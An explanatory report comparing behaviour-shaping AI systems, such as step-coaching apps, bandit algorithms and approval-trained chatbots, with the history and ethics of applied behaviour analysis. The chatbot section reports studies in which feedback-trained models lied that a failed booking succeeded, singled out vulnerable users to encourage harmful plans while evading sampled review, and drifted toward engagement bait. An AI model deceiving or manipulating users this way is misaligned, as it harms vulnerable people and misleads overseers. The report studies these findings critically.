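# AI systems built to shape human behaviour, and the precedent of applied behaviour analysis

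## What is applied behaviour analysis, and why compare AI with it?

Applied behaviour analysis (ABA) is a family of methods for changing what people do by altering what comes before and after their actions. Schools, addiction clinics and businesses have all used it, but it is best known for its use with autistic people, and it is the most common therapy for autistic children in the United States. A therapist picks a specific, observable action, called the target behaviour, such as asking for a drink or staying in a chair. The therapist then counts how often it happens, arranges a reward for it, and changes the plan if the count doesn't change. This report compares AI with ABA because some AI systems now go through much the same steps with their users.

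Autism is a developmental condition, present from early childhood, that affects how a person communicates and relates to others, usually with repetitive movements, intense interests or unusual reactions to sound and touch. About 1 in 31 American eight-year-olds has the diagnosis, according to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025), a study of the autism therapy the US military provides for its families. The diagnosis covers both people who never learn to speak and people who need little help.

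On the medical view of disability, an autistic person's difficulties come from a disorder in that person, and the natural response is to treat it. Neurodiversity is the idea that human brains vary, that autism is part of this variation, and that many of the difficulties come from surroundings built for other kinds of people. Someone can accept this idea and still think autism is disabling. But the two views can lead to different judgements about particular target behaviours. A programme that teaches a boy to stop flapping his hands looks like treatment on the medical view, but on the neurodiversity view it may look like a lot of work to remove a harmless behaviour.

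### The vocabulary

A reinforcer is any consequence that makes a behaviour more likely to happen again. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (Leaf, Cihon and colleagues, 2021), a defence of the field by behaviour analysts, parents and autistic people, gives the example of a favourite television show after homework. The show is a reinforcer only if the child does homework more often from then on. Because the definition depends on the effect and not on what the adult intended, a scolding can be a reinforcer for a child who wants company.

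Reinforcement can also work by taking something unpleasant away. A car's seat-belt alarm stops when the driver buckles up, so drivers learn to buckle up. Behaviour analysts call this negative reinforcement, and people often confuse it with punishment, which is a consequence that makes a behaviour less likely. A speeding ticket is a punishment in this sense if the driver slows down afterwards. An unpleasant consequence used to reduce a behaviour is called an aversive, and aversives in ABA have ranged from a firm "No" to electric shock.

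Extinction means no longer supplying the consequence that kept a behaviour going. If a teacher who used to hurry over at every tantrum stops doing so, the tantrums fade in time, though they often get worse first. A teacher who gives in at that point rewards the loudest tantrum so far and teaches the child that holding out sometimes works.

That last effect depends on the schedule of reinforcement, the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. A fixed schedule gives a reward after a set number of responses or a set time, such as a token for every fifth right answer. On a variable schedule, that number or time varies unpredictably around an average, as on a slot machine. Animals and people on a variable schedule tend to respond quickly and steadily, and they continue long after the rewards stop because they are used to long runs without one. Therapists commonly reward every correct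 response while a skill is new, then reward it less often.

A prompt is help that makes the right response likely, such as pointing or guiding a hand. Shaping teaches behaviour that the person does not yet show at all. The therapist rewards a rough approximation at first, then only closer and closer ones.

### One trial, step by step

The classic ABA lesson is discrete trial training, which breaks a skill into small parts and drills each one. In *Discrete Trial Training*, a guide for practitioners, Sam (2025) warns that people often use the term interchangeably with "ABA", though it is only one of several ABA methods.

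Suppose a therapist wants to teach a four-year-old girl to hand over a cup when asked. The therapist puts a cup and a shoe on the table and gives the instruction, "Give me the cup." In early trials the therapist also prompts her by guiding her hand to the cup. When she picks it up, the therapist immediately says "That's right!" and lets her play with a favourite toy for a few seconds. The therapist records the trial on a data sheet, pauses (for one to five seconds, according to the Association for Science in Autism Treatment, ASAT) and starts again. Over many trials the therapist fades the prompt, first to a touch on the elbow and then to nothing. Without this fading, she might learn to follow the hand and never attend to the word.

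If she picks the shoe or does nothing, the therapist has three options under the checklist in the National Professional Development Center on Autism Spectrum Disorders' *Discrete Trial Training*. The therapist can give corrective feedback and start again, prompt a response and then reward it and record it as prompted, or run another trial with less help.

A common rule is that the therapist counts the piece as learned and moves on once the child gets eight out of ten right. Ramos (2025), in *MIEBL*, calculated what such a score implies about the child's true chance of getting the item right, which nobody can observe. After eight correct answers in ten, the probability that this chance is at least 90% is only 0.14, and the probability that it is at least 80% is 0.47. Ten out of ten raises the first figure to 0.86. The calculation assumes that one trial does not influence the next, which is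 doubtful when the same question comes ten times in a row, but the main problem is that ten trials are very few. The trials also test only cups on a table, so the results don't show whether the girl will fetch a cup in a noisy kitchen.

### What a behaviour achieves

Before trying to reduce a behaviour, a behaviour analyst is supposed to find out what the person gets from it. Ivar Lovaas, the psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who became the field's best-known figure, learned this from a mistake in the early 1960s. According to the University of Oregon's *Ivar Lovaas, 1927-2010*, he and his students worked six hours a day with Beth, a nine-year-old in a state hospital who injured herself, and the attention they gave her made the self-injury worse.

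Analysts look for such effects systematically through a functional assessment. They describe the behaviour exactly, record what happens just before and after it, guess what keeps it going, and check the guess by observing further or by changing one thing at a time. The usual candidates are attention, escape from a demand, access to an object or activity, and the sensation the behaviour produces.

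Suppose a boy bites his hand mostly when he is given a worksheet, and the adult in the classroom then takes it away. Biting gets him out of the work. Ignoring the bites will do little if the worksheet still goes away, and punishing them leaves him with no way out. Under a plan based on the assessment, adults would teach him to hand over a card that means "break", and would give him a break every time he used it. They might also check whether the worksheet is too hard. The assessment identifies what purpose the behaviour serves, but not whether anyone ought to change it.

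### From Skinner to the insurers

The principles of applied behaviour analysis came from animal laboratories. In the 1930s and 1940s the psychologist B. F. Skinner showed that he could build up complex behaviour in animals by varying the pattern of rewards. During the Second World War he trained pigeons to peck at pictures of targets so that they could steer missiles. The University of Oregon's *Applied Behavior Analysis* describes how this work was extended to autism. In 1960 Charles Ferster, who had worked in Skinner's pigeon laboratory, and the psychiatrist Marian DeMyer put autistic children from an institution in a room with a key that released coins and with vending machines that took them. Candy was the favourite purchase, and by changing when and how often it came, the researchers changed what the children did. The work was slow, but it suggested that autistic children learn from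 consequences as other people do, which many at the time doubted.

*Application of Operant Conditioning Procedures to the Behavior Problems* (Wolf, Risley and Mees, 1964) describes the first well-known treatment case, a three-and-a-half-year-old boy called Dicky. Surgeons had removed the lenses of his eyes because of cataracts, and an ophthalmologist expected him to lose his central vision permanently unless he began wearing glasses within six months, but he refused to wear them. A hospital attendant first paired the click of a toy noisemaker with bites of candy or fruit until the click itself worked as a reward. She then left empty glasses frames around the room and rewarded Dicky for picking them up, carrying them, and bringing them closer to his eyes.

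Five weeks of this produced little progress. Candy and fruit were weak rewards for Dicky, and the ward staff did not like to deprive a child of food. The researchers made his breakfast depend on progress, and then spent a day running the sessions themselves. By two that afternoon he had eaten only a few pieces of dry cereal, and they brought ice cream. Within about half an hour he was holding the glasses in place and looking through them. When he left hospital he was wearing them about twelve hours a day.

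He had also taken to throwing them. Staff began shutting him in his room for ten minutes after each throw, and the throwing stopped within five days. They dropped the rule, and after about three weeks he was throwing as often as before. They brought it back, and within six days the throwing had almost stopped. This on-off design is good evidence that the consequence controlled the behaviour, though it involved only one child and relied on attendants' notes. Few people would object to saving a boy's sight, but the method depended on a three-year-old being hungry. Later arguments about ABA are often also about the methods used to reach a goal that few people oppose.

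At UCLA, Lovaas went much further with aversives. Some of the children he saw had bitten their fingers so badly that surgeons had to amputate, and extinction would have meant letting children hit themselves thousands of times before the behaviour faded. With parents' permission, he began with slaps, then moved to electric shock because he could control the dose. He used electrified floor grids and a hand-held device that gave a painful one-second shock.

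How far Lovaas confined shock to such emergencies is disputed. Leaf and colleagues maintain that he used it for life-threatening self-injury and not for repetitive habits. But *Screams, Slaps & Love*, a 1965 article in *Life*, reports that he shocked nine-year-old Pamela through her bare feet when she stared at her hand during a reading lesson, and again when she had a screaming fit. The article also shows a researcher slapping a boy called Billy for not paying attention, and reports that in the first months the children got no regular meals, only spoonfuls of food for right answers. Its prose is lurid, though it also describes hourly play breaks and Billy learning, after some 90,000 trials, to ask for things by name. It is still the better source on how Lovaas used shock, because its account of Pamela is specific and dates from the time. Two of his defenders worked with him for years, but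 they place the shocks before the UCLA project whose history they know best.

Leaf and colleagues report that spanking had replaced shock by the 1970s, and that the project had given up spanking too by the end of that decade. They say the field abandoned shock, but name one exception, the Judge Rotenberg Center. In a 1974 study, Lovaas and a student also used conditioning to make a four-year-old boy act less femininely.

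According to *Educational Interventions for Children and Youth with Autism*, after Lovaas reported striking results with young children in 1987, parents pressed schools to provide ABA, some through the courts. The National Academies found that between 2007 and 2019, all 50 US states adopted laws or guidance requiring certain commercial health plans to cover ABA for autistic people. Today, a technician usually works directly with the child, while a more highly trained behaviour analyst designs and supervises the programme.

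### Drills, play and whole programmes

The treatment that insurance covers varies a great deal. The National Academies distinguish focused interventions, which use a few techniques on one goal such as toileting, from comprehensive programmes, which work on many areas of development together. Lovaas's programme for young children was comprehensive and averaged 40 hours a week. Children now often get fewer hours. Sara Germansky, a behaviour analyst in New York, says in the Child Mind Institute's *The Controversy Around ABA* that most get 10 or 20 a week.

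The teaching style has also changed. Germansky gives the example of a lesson on colours that looks like play. She has a red car and a yellow car. When the boy asks for a car, she asks which one, and he gets it once he has said "the red car" and picked it out. In a drill, he might name the colour to earn a token that has nothing to do with cars. *Implementation of a computer-assisted intervention for autism in schools*, the protocol for a school trial, makes the same distinction between discrete trials and pivotal response training, a looser method in which the child sets the pace and has to ask for the toy he wants. Germansky expects skills learned this way to carry over better into ordinary life.

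According to the Child Mind Institute, most programmes have moved away from drills at a table, while *Educational Interventions for Children and Youth with Autism* calls these drills, known as discrete trials, pervasive in education. Both may be right if the first describes clinics and the second describes schools. In both drills and play, the adult decides what the child must do to get the toy car. Play makes that control more pleasant but also harder to notice.

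### The comparison with AI

In this report, behaviour-shaping AI means an AI system that selects prompts, feedback or rewards to change what its user does. For example, the makers of a coaching app might want people to walk more. They choose a behaviour (daily steps), the phone measures it, the app sends praise or points, and the software changes the timing or wording when the step count falls. An ABA programme follows the same cycle of choosing a behaviour, measuring it, rewarding it and adjusting the approach.

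The two practices are occasionally combined. In *Developing and Testing a Robot-Assisted Intervention for Children With Autism*, researchers taught educators to run lessons with a robot as ordinary ABA trials, each with a cue ("Touch the robot in turn"), a prompt, the child's touch, praise and a pause. The educators gave the prompts and praise themselves, which is different from having software decide on them.

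The comparison still has to be tested, and the shared loop does not prove much by itself, since school marks, loyalty cards and a parent's praise fit it too. ABA is a more useful precedent than those because people have spent some sixty years disputing, with evidence, what goes wrong when one party deliberately shapes another's behaviour. Their disputes come down to four questions that anyone can ask about an AI system: who chooses the behaviour, who consents, whether it works, and whether it does harm.

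The answers may not carry over to AI. An adult who installs a walking app has picked the goal and can delete the app, whereas Dicky could not choose the goal of his treatment or end it. But a behaviour analyst writes the target down where a parent or an insurer can object to it, and a therapist in the room can see a child crying and stop. A companion chatbot may shape its user's habits even if no one has written down a target.

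## How does an AI system reinforce behaviour in a person?

Computer scientists borrowed the word "reinforcement" from psychology and changed its meaning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number after each one, calculated by a formula called the reward function. The number is only an input to the arithmetic that adjusts the program so that high numbers come more often. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss can learn this way with no person involved.

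Software can use ABA to change a person's behaviour without learning anything itself. *The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial* (2015) describes a programme for inactive, overweight adults that took its method from behaviour analysis. Each day a "percentile-shaping algorithm" set a new step goal from the person's last nine valid days. If such a rule picks the fourth-highest of the nine counts, for example, the goal is always one that the person has reached on four recent days, and it rises as they improve. In one version of the programme, participants got praise and a reward point as soon as they met a goal. The programme used a fixed rule to do the shaping that therapists do by hand.

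The two processes are linked when the machine's reward depends on what the person does. The best-documented case is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking and has been through four trials since 2015. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), at each decision time the app takes in the user's situation, such as the hour, the weather and recent activity, and either sends a walking suggestion or sends nothing. The software then computes a reward from the user's behaviour. In one version, according to *Did we personalize?* (2023), the reward was the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes, so a rise from 100 steps to 200 counted as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The app learns from the user's walking, and its suggestions, if they work, change how much the user walks.

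A suggestion to walk is a prompt, not reinforcement, because it comes before the walk. A message such as "You walked 8,000 steps yesterday. Great job!" comes afterwards and can act as a reinforcer. Many coaching apps use both, and the software more often sends whichever messages tended to come before more steps, without distinguishing prompts from reinforcers.

### A bandit, step by step

Many of these apps use a method called a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide his coins between trying each one and playing the one that has paid best so far. A coaching app chooses between kinds of message in the same way. "Contextual" means that the software also records the circumstances in which each kind worked.

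Take an office worker who wants to reach 7,000 steps a day. At noon his app sends him feedback on yesterday's count, a fact about health, or a suggestion of somewhere to walk. The designers have defined the reward as the steps he takes in the next hour, and the only circumstance they record is whether it is a workday. His first week, with invented figures, goes like this:

| Day | Circumstance | Message | Steps in the next hour | Average so far for this message in this circumstance |
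|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Workday | Feedback | 700 | 700 |
| Tuesday | Workday | Health fact | 300 | 300 |
| Wednesday | Workday | Place to walk | 200 | 200 |
| Thursday | Workday | Feedback | 500 | 600 |
| Friday | Workday | Health fact | 500 | 400 |
| Saturday | Day off | Place to walk | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Sunday | Day off | Feedback | 400 | 400 |

On the second Monday the app compares the workday averages: 600 for feedback, 400 for the health fact and 200 for the place to walk. It will probably send feedback, but the designers also want it to keep testing the other two. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, the app might send the message with the highest average so far on 80% of days and pick at random from all three on the rest. It then has about an 87% chance of sending feedback and about a 7% chance of sending each of the others.

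Suppose feedback goes out, a meeting overruns, and he takes no steps. The app moves its estimate part of the way towards the new result:

new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) ÷ number of tries

That gives 600 + (0 − 600) ÷ 3 = 400, the same as the health fact, so one long meeting has erased the lead gained from feedback. The app cannot distinguish an ineffective message from a busy day unless its designers also give it his calendar.

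Over the whole first week, including the weekend, suggesting a place to walk averages 850 steps and giving feedback averages 533. An app that ignored the difference between workdays and days off would therefore suggest a place to walk on Monday, even though that is the worst choice for a workday.

The app's reward also differs from the man's goal. If he moves his evening walk to lunchtime, the app's score rises but his daily total stays the same.

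Working systems usually replace the table with a statistical model that can take in many circumstances at once. They may also explore more subtly, using a method called Thompson sampling. The software keeps a range of plausible values for each message, draws one value at random from each range, and sends the message with the highest draw. A message with few tries has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again. HeartSteps uses this method to decide whether to send a suggestion. As Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, the app sends one with a probability that matches its current estimate of the chance that sending will help. Sending nothing has to be an option because people who get too many prompts grow used to them, find them a burden, and stop using the app.

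### Do coaching systems change what people do?

The first HeartSteps trial tested the activity suggestions before the app had a learning algorithm to choose them. Five times a day for six weeks, the app decided at random whether to send each of 44 adults a suggestion. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports that a suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by 14%, or about 35 steps. If the suggestions had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6 times in 100, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100.

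*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which applied the same kind of learning to medication. The researchers gave 60 people with type 2 diabetes pill bottles with electronic caps that recorded each opening. For six months, 29 of them also got a daily text message from an algorithm whose reward was the share of the day's doses taken. It chose among features such as a mention of loved ones, a count of recent good days, or a warning about the harm of skipping pills. Patients who got messages took 74.3% of their doses, against 67.7% for those who got none. Adjusting for differences between the groups widened the gap to 13.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1), so about half of it comes from the adjustment. Because nobody got ordinary, unpersonalised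 messages, the trial cannot separate the benefit of the learning from the benefit of a daily text.

The algorithm favoured warnings at first and later moved towards messages about the pills' benefits. It might easily have kept favouring warnings if they had worked better, because its reward counted only pills taken and not how much the messages frightened people.

DIAMANTE, a trial with 168 people who had diabetes and symptoms of depression, compared text messages chosen by a bandit algorithm with messages chosen at random. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) found that daily steps rose by an estimated 19% over 24 weeks in the bandit group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in a group that got only a weekly question about mood. These results are weaker evidence for the algorithm than they appear,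 because the groups differed in other ways. The bandit skipped the feedback message on 6% of days, compared with 19.5% in the random group, and skipped the motivational message less often too, so its users got more messages as well as better-chosen ones. They also walked less on the first day (about 2,300 steps, compared with 3,500 in the random group), which left them more room to improve. The trial was smaller than planned, and the analysis left out people with fewer than 28 days of step data.

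A larger trial of texts for depression and anxiety found no clear benefit from using a learning algorithm to choose them. In StayWell, the algorithm's reward was the user's own daily mood rating, from 1 to 9. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, followed 1,121 adults for 60 days. Symptoms fell by about a quarter in every group, including the one that got only the mood question and an occasional reply to it, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the algorithm had too little data. It built a separate model for each person and chose among seven options (six kinds of tip, or none) and three times of day, so it could try each of the 21 combinations fewer than three times on average.

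The biggest test so far is PEARL, which Google ran with users of its Fitbit activity trackers. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned 13,463 adults to one of four groups for 60 days. One group got no extra messages and another got one message a day at random. In the third group, the choice of message followed a fixed rule that used answers to an opening survey. In the fourth, a bandit chose among six themes and two times of day. Its reward was the change from the person's usual walking over the 24 hours after the message:

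reward = (steps taken − usual steps) ÷ usual steps

If a woman who usually walks 5,000 steps walks 6,000, the reward is 0.2. The algorithm pooled everyone's data, so unlike StayWell, it did not depend on a few weeks of one person's behaviour.

In the first month, people in the bandit group gained 296 more daily steps than people who got no extra messages, and 218 more than people who got random ones. By the second month those leads had shrunk to 210 and 147. Only the 210-step lead was still statistically significant, and it was not among the four comparisons that the researchers had named in advance as the main test, none of which was significant. The learning may still have helped, since the uncertainty around the 147 steps runs from roughly no benefit to about 300 steps. The analysis covers only 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the paper gives 68%), because many withdrew, did not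 qualify or did not wear the tracker enough.

It is also unclear how much the bandit used what it had learned. Lee and colleagues define epsilon as the chance of a random choice and set it at 0.7 or 0.8. By that definition, most messages would be random, but another sentence in the paper implies the reverse.

Together, the trials suggest that automated messages can get people to walk a little more or take more of their pills, at least for a while. There is weaker evidence that learning which message to send adds much. Lee and colleagues think the effect faded because the reward counted only the next day's steps and gave no credit for keeping people active.

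According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the next version of the HeartSteps app will target how people feel about physical activity, because recent research suggests that those feelings do more to keep people active than short bursts of walking do. The app would then try to change what its users like as well as what they do.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

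The maker of a walking app has chosen a target behaviour for its users, but a chatbot's developer may not have. Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce replies, and developers often train them further on human approval. People rate replies, engineers train a second model to predict the ratings, and those predictions become the chatbot's reward. Companies now combine this with other methods, such as training on examples generated from written principles, but human ratings still play a central part.

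A chatbot usually learns between versions and across many users, so it need not adapt to one person the way StayWell did. If the reward goes up when users come back, training will favour replies that bring them back, whether or not anyone intended that.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on user feedback could do in a bad case. The researchers trained a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Admitting the failure earned poor ratings, so the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they wanted to travel in bad weather. In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use. Some gave better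 ratings to replies that encouraged the behaviour, and the model learned to give those users such replies.

When the researchers made only 2% of users open to this kind of influence, the model learned to identify them from details in their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. When the researchers used another model to filter the worst conversations out of the training data, the harmful behaviour sometimes became subtler.

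These users were artificial, though. The researchers had instructed a language model to describe the vulnerable ones as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and real people don't come with such descriptions. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users would.

Meta later tried a related method with real users of its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can add to the chatbot's replies. They chose hearts over other signals partly because hearts correlated with users returning. When hearts made up a 10-percentage-point larger share of a new user's reactions, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The team trained a model to predict hearts and added its score to the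 chatbot's existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Han and colleagues then assigned users at random to different versions. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The replies became more cheerful. Measured helpfulness and safety both fell, although they write in their introduction that the models kept both. Helpfulness fell further when hearts counted for more. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot also began writing "Bye! Sending Love!" because people often give a heart as they end a conversation.

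That farewell looks like a prompt in the ABA sense, because it sets up the moment when people tend to tap the heart, whether or not the conversation helped them. The test shows that training on users' reactions can change how often users react, the same kind of two-way loop that HeartSteps has with steps. More hearts don't necessarily make people return, since satisfied users may simply be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. Meta's researchers also found that hearts and helpfulness mostly agreed, and the lighter version lost little helpfulness. Approval is a reasonable guide to whether an answer was useful, as long as it isn't the only measure.

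Real users do sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them, a response that Williams and colleagues had to simulate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for those that could leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions out of line with the user's own values. The most common problem was a distorted picture of reality, and its severe form appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems. The study does not show that any model learned to seek out vulnerable people.

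Some of these users had Claude write all their messages to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. They copied the text with few changes and came straight back for the next instruction. A behaviour analyst might suspect negative reinforcement, because each reply removes the discomfort of not knowing what to write. The conversations alone cannot confirm this, because they offer no comparison with similar people who got a different kind of reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to hand over some decisions. But a few users who had sent such messages later said they regretted it, which a rating given right after a reply cannot capture.

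### What behaviour analysts say

Behaviour analysts have written about AI mostly in terms of how it learns from reinforcement, rather than how it reinforces behaviour in people. A September 2025 post on the blog of ABA International, an association of behaviour analysts, calls Skinner the Prometheus of AI, half in jest, because reinforcement learning was inspired by the way animals learn. The author warns against assuming that machines and animals learn alike, and proposes testing this by putting AI systems on the schedules of reinforcement that Skinner used with pigeons to see whether the same patterns appear. The author found plenty of work on reinforcement learning by computer scientists, but no basic studies of this kind.

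According to the post, AI is frightening because people have given it a good deal of influence over their lives without understanding how it behaves. The post also mentions that neurodiversity advocates have cast behaviour analysts as the monster, but it calls the misuses of ABA "purported" and does not pursue the complaint.

The author also blames many of humanity's worst problems on reinforcement, because people chase immediate rewards and respond weakly to bad consequences that are delayed or uncertain. Training an AI on users' approval can build in the same weakness, since users give a thumbs-up within seconds and any regret comes later. Behaviour analysts can test whether a chatbot's replies reinforce what its users do by using the on-off design that showed what stopped Dicky throwing his glasses. A company could make the replies warmer for two weeks, return to the old style for two,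 and then repeat the change, while counting how often the same people came back.

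## Who chooses the behaviours to be changed?

A behaviour analyst can use the same praise and tokens to teach a child to speak up or to keep quiet, so somebody has to choose which to teach. In classroom studies of the late 1960s, schools usually made that choice. By 1972 two behaviour analysts, Richard Winett and Robin Winkler, had begun to worry about the goals their colleagues were accepting from schools.

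Winett and Winkler looked through classroom studies in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, the field's main journal, to see which behaviours researchers rewarded and which they tried to stop. Children typically earned rewards for staying in their seats, looking at their work and not talking. Winett and Winkler subtitled their article "Be Still, Be Quiet, Be Docile". Some quiet is useful in a room of thirty children, but they thought researchers had adopted the schools' idea of a good pupil without asking whether sitting still helped anyone learn.

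This can happen without bad motives. The person who asks for a programme is usually the one bothered by the behaviour. A teacher who asks for quiet, for example, gets relief when the noise stops. In ABA's terms, that relief is negative reinforcement, which makes the teacher more likely to ask for quiet again.

*Listening with Humility* (Mathur, Tarbox and colleagues, 2026), a dialogue between behaviour analysts and scholars critical of the field, reports that another behaviour analyst, James Holland, put the question more broadly in 1978. He asked whether behaviour modification was helping vulnerable people or getting compliance from those who lacked the power to speak up for themselves. By then the journal had already published an argument about a boy in that position.

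### The treatment of Kirk Murphy

In 1970 the parents of four-year-old Kirk Murphy brought him to UCLA. He liked dolls and dresses, preferred playing with girls, and said that he was a girl and wanted to be a mother. Ivar Lovaas and George Rekers, a doctoral student, treated him for ten months, funded by the National Institute of Mental Health. They published the case in 1974, calling him "Kraig".

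In the clinic, the researchers offered Kirk two sets of toys. The boys' set included a toy submachine gun, soldiers and a dump truck, and the girls' set included a baby doll, a crib and tea dishes. His mother praised him when he played with the boys' toys and ignored him when he played with the girls' toys. Johnson (2022) reports in *The weight of harm* that when Kirk had tantrums because she was ignoring him, the researchers told her she was doing the right thing.

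At home he earned blue tokens for things like washing his hands and could exchange them for candy and favourite activities. His mother gave him red tokens, at first for disobedience and later for feminine gestures, taking female roles in games, and playing with dolls or with girls. A red token could mean losing a blue one, a time-out or a spanking from his father.

The treatment largely worked by the researchers' own measures. All four feminine behaviours disappeared at home, and the boy played only with the boys' toys in the clinic. But the change did not carry over to when he was alone, and Rekers and Lovaas wrote that he might be hiding his femininity from adults, a behaviour autistic people would now recognise as masking. His mother began complaining that he had become a reckless "rough-neck". The researchers reassured her that mild delinquency would be easier to correct later than feminine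 behaviour.

Kirk's parents had asked for the treatment, and nearly every adult with authority over him agreed with its goal. In *Atypical Gender Development and Psychosocial Adjustment*, Rekers (1977) gave eight reasons for going ahead, including that the boy was unhappy, that his parents feared he would become transsexual, transvestite or homosexual, that psychiatry classed all three as mental disorders, and that California law treated homosexual behaviour as a crime. Rekers also wrote that the goal fitted the Christian values he shared with the parents.

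Two replies appeared in the same issue. One was *Implications of the Stereotyping and Modification of Sex Role* (Nordyke, Baer and colleagues, 1977). Donald Baer had co-written the field's founding statement of principles in 1968, which raised the question of how important a behaviour is to the person who engages in it. He and his colleagues saw little sign that anyone had asked this about Kirk. They wanted evidence that he was suffering from isolation, and they doubted that other people's scorn was a reason to treat him. They pointed out that feminists and pacifists are scorned too, but don't usually wish they had been treated in childhood to prevent it.

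Rekers answered that the outcomes he wanted to prevent were mental disorders, whereas feminism was not. That argument depended on what was officially listed as a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list in 1973, after Kirk's treatment but before the article came out. According to Johnson, 58% of the 10,000 members who voted supported the removal.

The other reply came from Winkler, who had co-written the 1972 critique of classroom programmes. In *What Type of Sex-Role Behavior Should Behavior Modifiers Promote?* (1977), Winkler attacked the prediction that Kirk was heading for one of these outcomes. The prediction rested largely on adults' memories of cross-gender behaviour in their own childhoods, and nobody knew how many boys like Kirk had grown up differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 boys in a city behave as Kirk did and five of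 them become the city's only transsexual adults. Every transsexual adult in the city will remember such a childhood, but a therapist who predicted this outcome for all 100 boys would be wrong about 95 of them. Rekers replied that some studies had followed boys as they grew up and found a raised risk, though he conceded that these studies couldn't show which of the three outcomes to expect.

Both replies proposed other targets. Nordyke and colleagues suggested working on Kirk's frequent crying, his fear of getting hurt and his inability to throw or catch a ball, since these would matter for a girl as much as for a boy. Winkler suggested rewarding a mixture of traits, such as standing up for oneself and being gentle, and mentioned that with older children a therapist could instead try to make the parents more accepting.

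Rekers rightly argued that facts alone cannot settle which behaviour is desirable. He asked whether parents should tolerate cheating if a survey found that 51% of adults were dishonest and happy. Winkler had already granted that his own proposal was a value judgement too. Rekers also said that the child's interests came before society's, but elsewhere he wrote that a parent could ask a therapist to prevent homosexuality on moral grounds even if the boy could have grown up contented. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because the goal in the second does not depend on any benefit to the boy. Nordyke and colleagues had warned that a therapist who acts only on the parents' concern becomes the parents' agent.

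Accounts also differ on how much violence the treatment involved. Rekers counted six mild "swats" in ten months, two for ordinary misbehaviour and four for feminine behaviour. Johnson quotes Kirk's brother, who remembered severe bruising, and Kirk's mother, who said that today it would be abuse. They were recalling events from about forty years earlier, but they had lived in the house, and Rekers may have counted only the swats that the parents told him about. His dissertation had described at least one earlier punishment by the father as severe. Even if Rekers's count is right, he knew about that earlier punishment and still made the father's spankings part of the programme.

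Rekers wrote in 1977 that Kirk Murphy, then ten, got on well with both boys and girls. Murphy died by suicide in 2003. His death alone cannot show what the treatment contributed to it, but a follow-up at age ten was too early to show how he would fare as an adult.

In 2020, after requests for retraction, the journal published an *Expression of Concern* instead. It acknowledged that the study would be unethical by today's standards, but found no clear evidence that it violated the standards of its time. Johnson disagrees, partly because one of the field's founders objected at the time. The journal's editorial also cited the study's federal funding, and Johnson answers that the government also funded the Tuskegee study, in which officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Johnson's argument is stronger. The journal received both replies to the study in 1975, so behaviour analysts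 could see the problem then, though two replies cannot show how many of their colleagues did.

### From Kirk to autistic children

Lovaas was already treating autistic children by 1965, before Kirk's case, but some critics see that case as the origin of ABA for autism. Bottema-Beutel, Kapp and colleagues (2023), for example, write in *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* that the autism therapy "was derived from" similar strategies for changing children's gender behaviour. The two projects did share their methods and, to some extent, the aim of making an unusual child look more like other children.

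Behavioural treatment for autism already had a wide range of targets in the 1970s. *Behavioral approaches to the treatment of early infantile autism* (1977), a research review, covers attempts to change self-injury, tantrums, toileting, speech, eye contact and "self-stimulation", the old term for movements such as rocking and hand-flapping. Some of these changes clearly benefit the child. A child who stops hitting his head avoids injury, and one who learns to use a toilet gains some privacy and independence. Teaching eye contact and still hands is harder to justify, because the main result is often that the child looks less autistic to other people.

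Lovaas's 1987 report on young children set the standard for success. According to Mathur and colleagues, it advocated making autistic children "indistinguishable" from their peers. Only an observer can judge whether a child has met that standard. A child could meet it while finding every school day exhausting. Another who has learned to ask for help with a device could fail because the device is visible.

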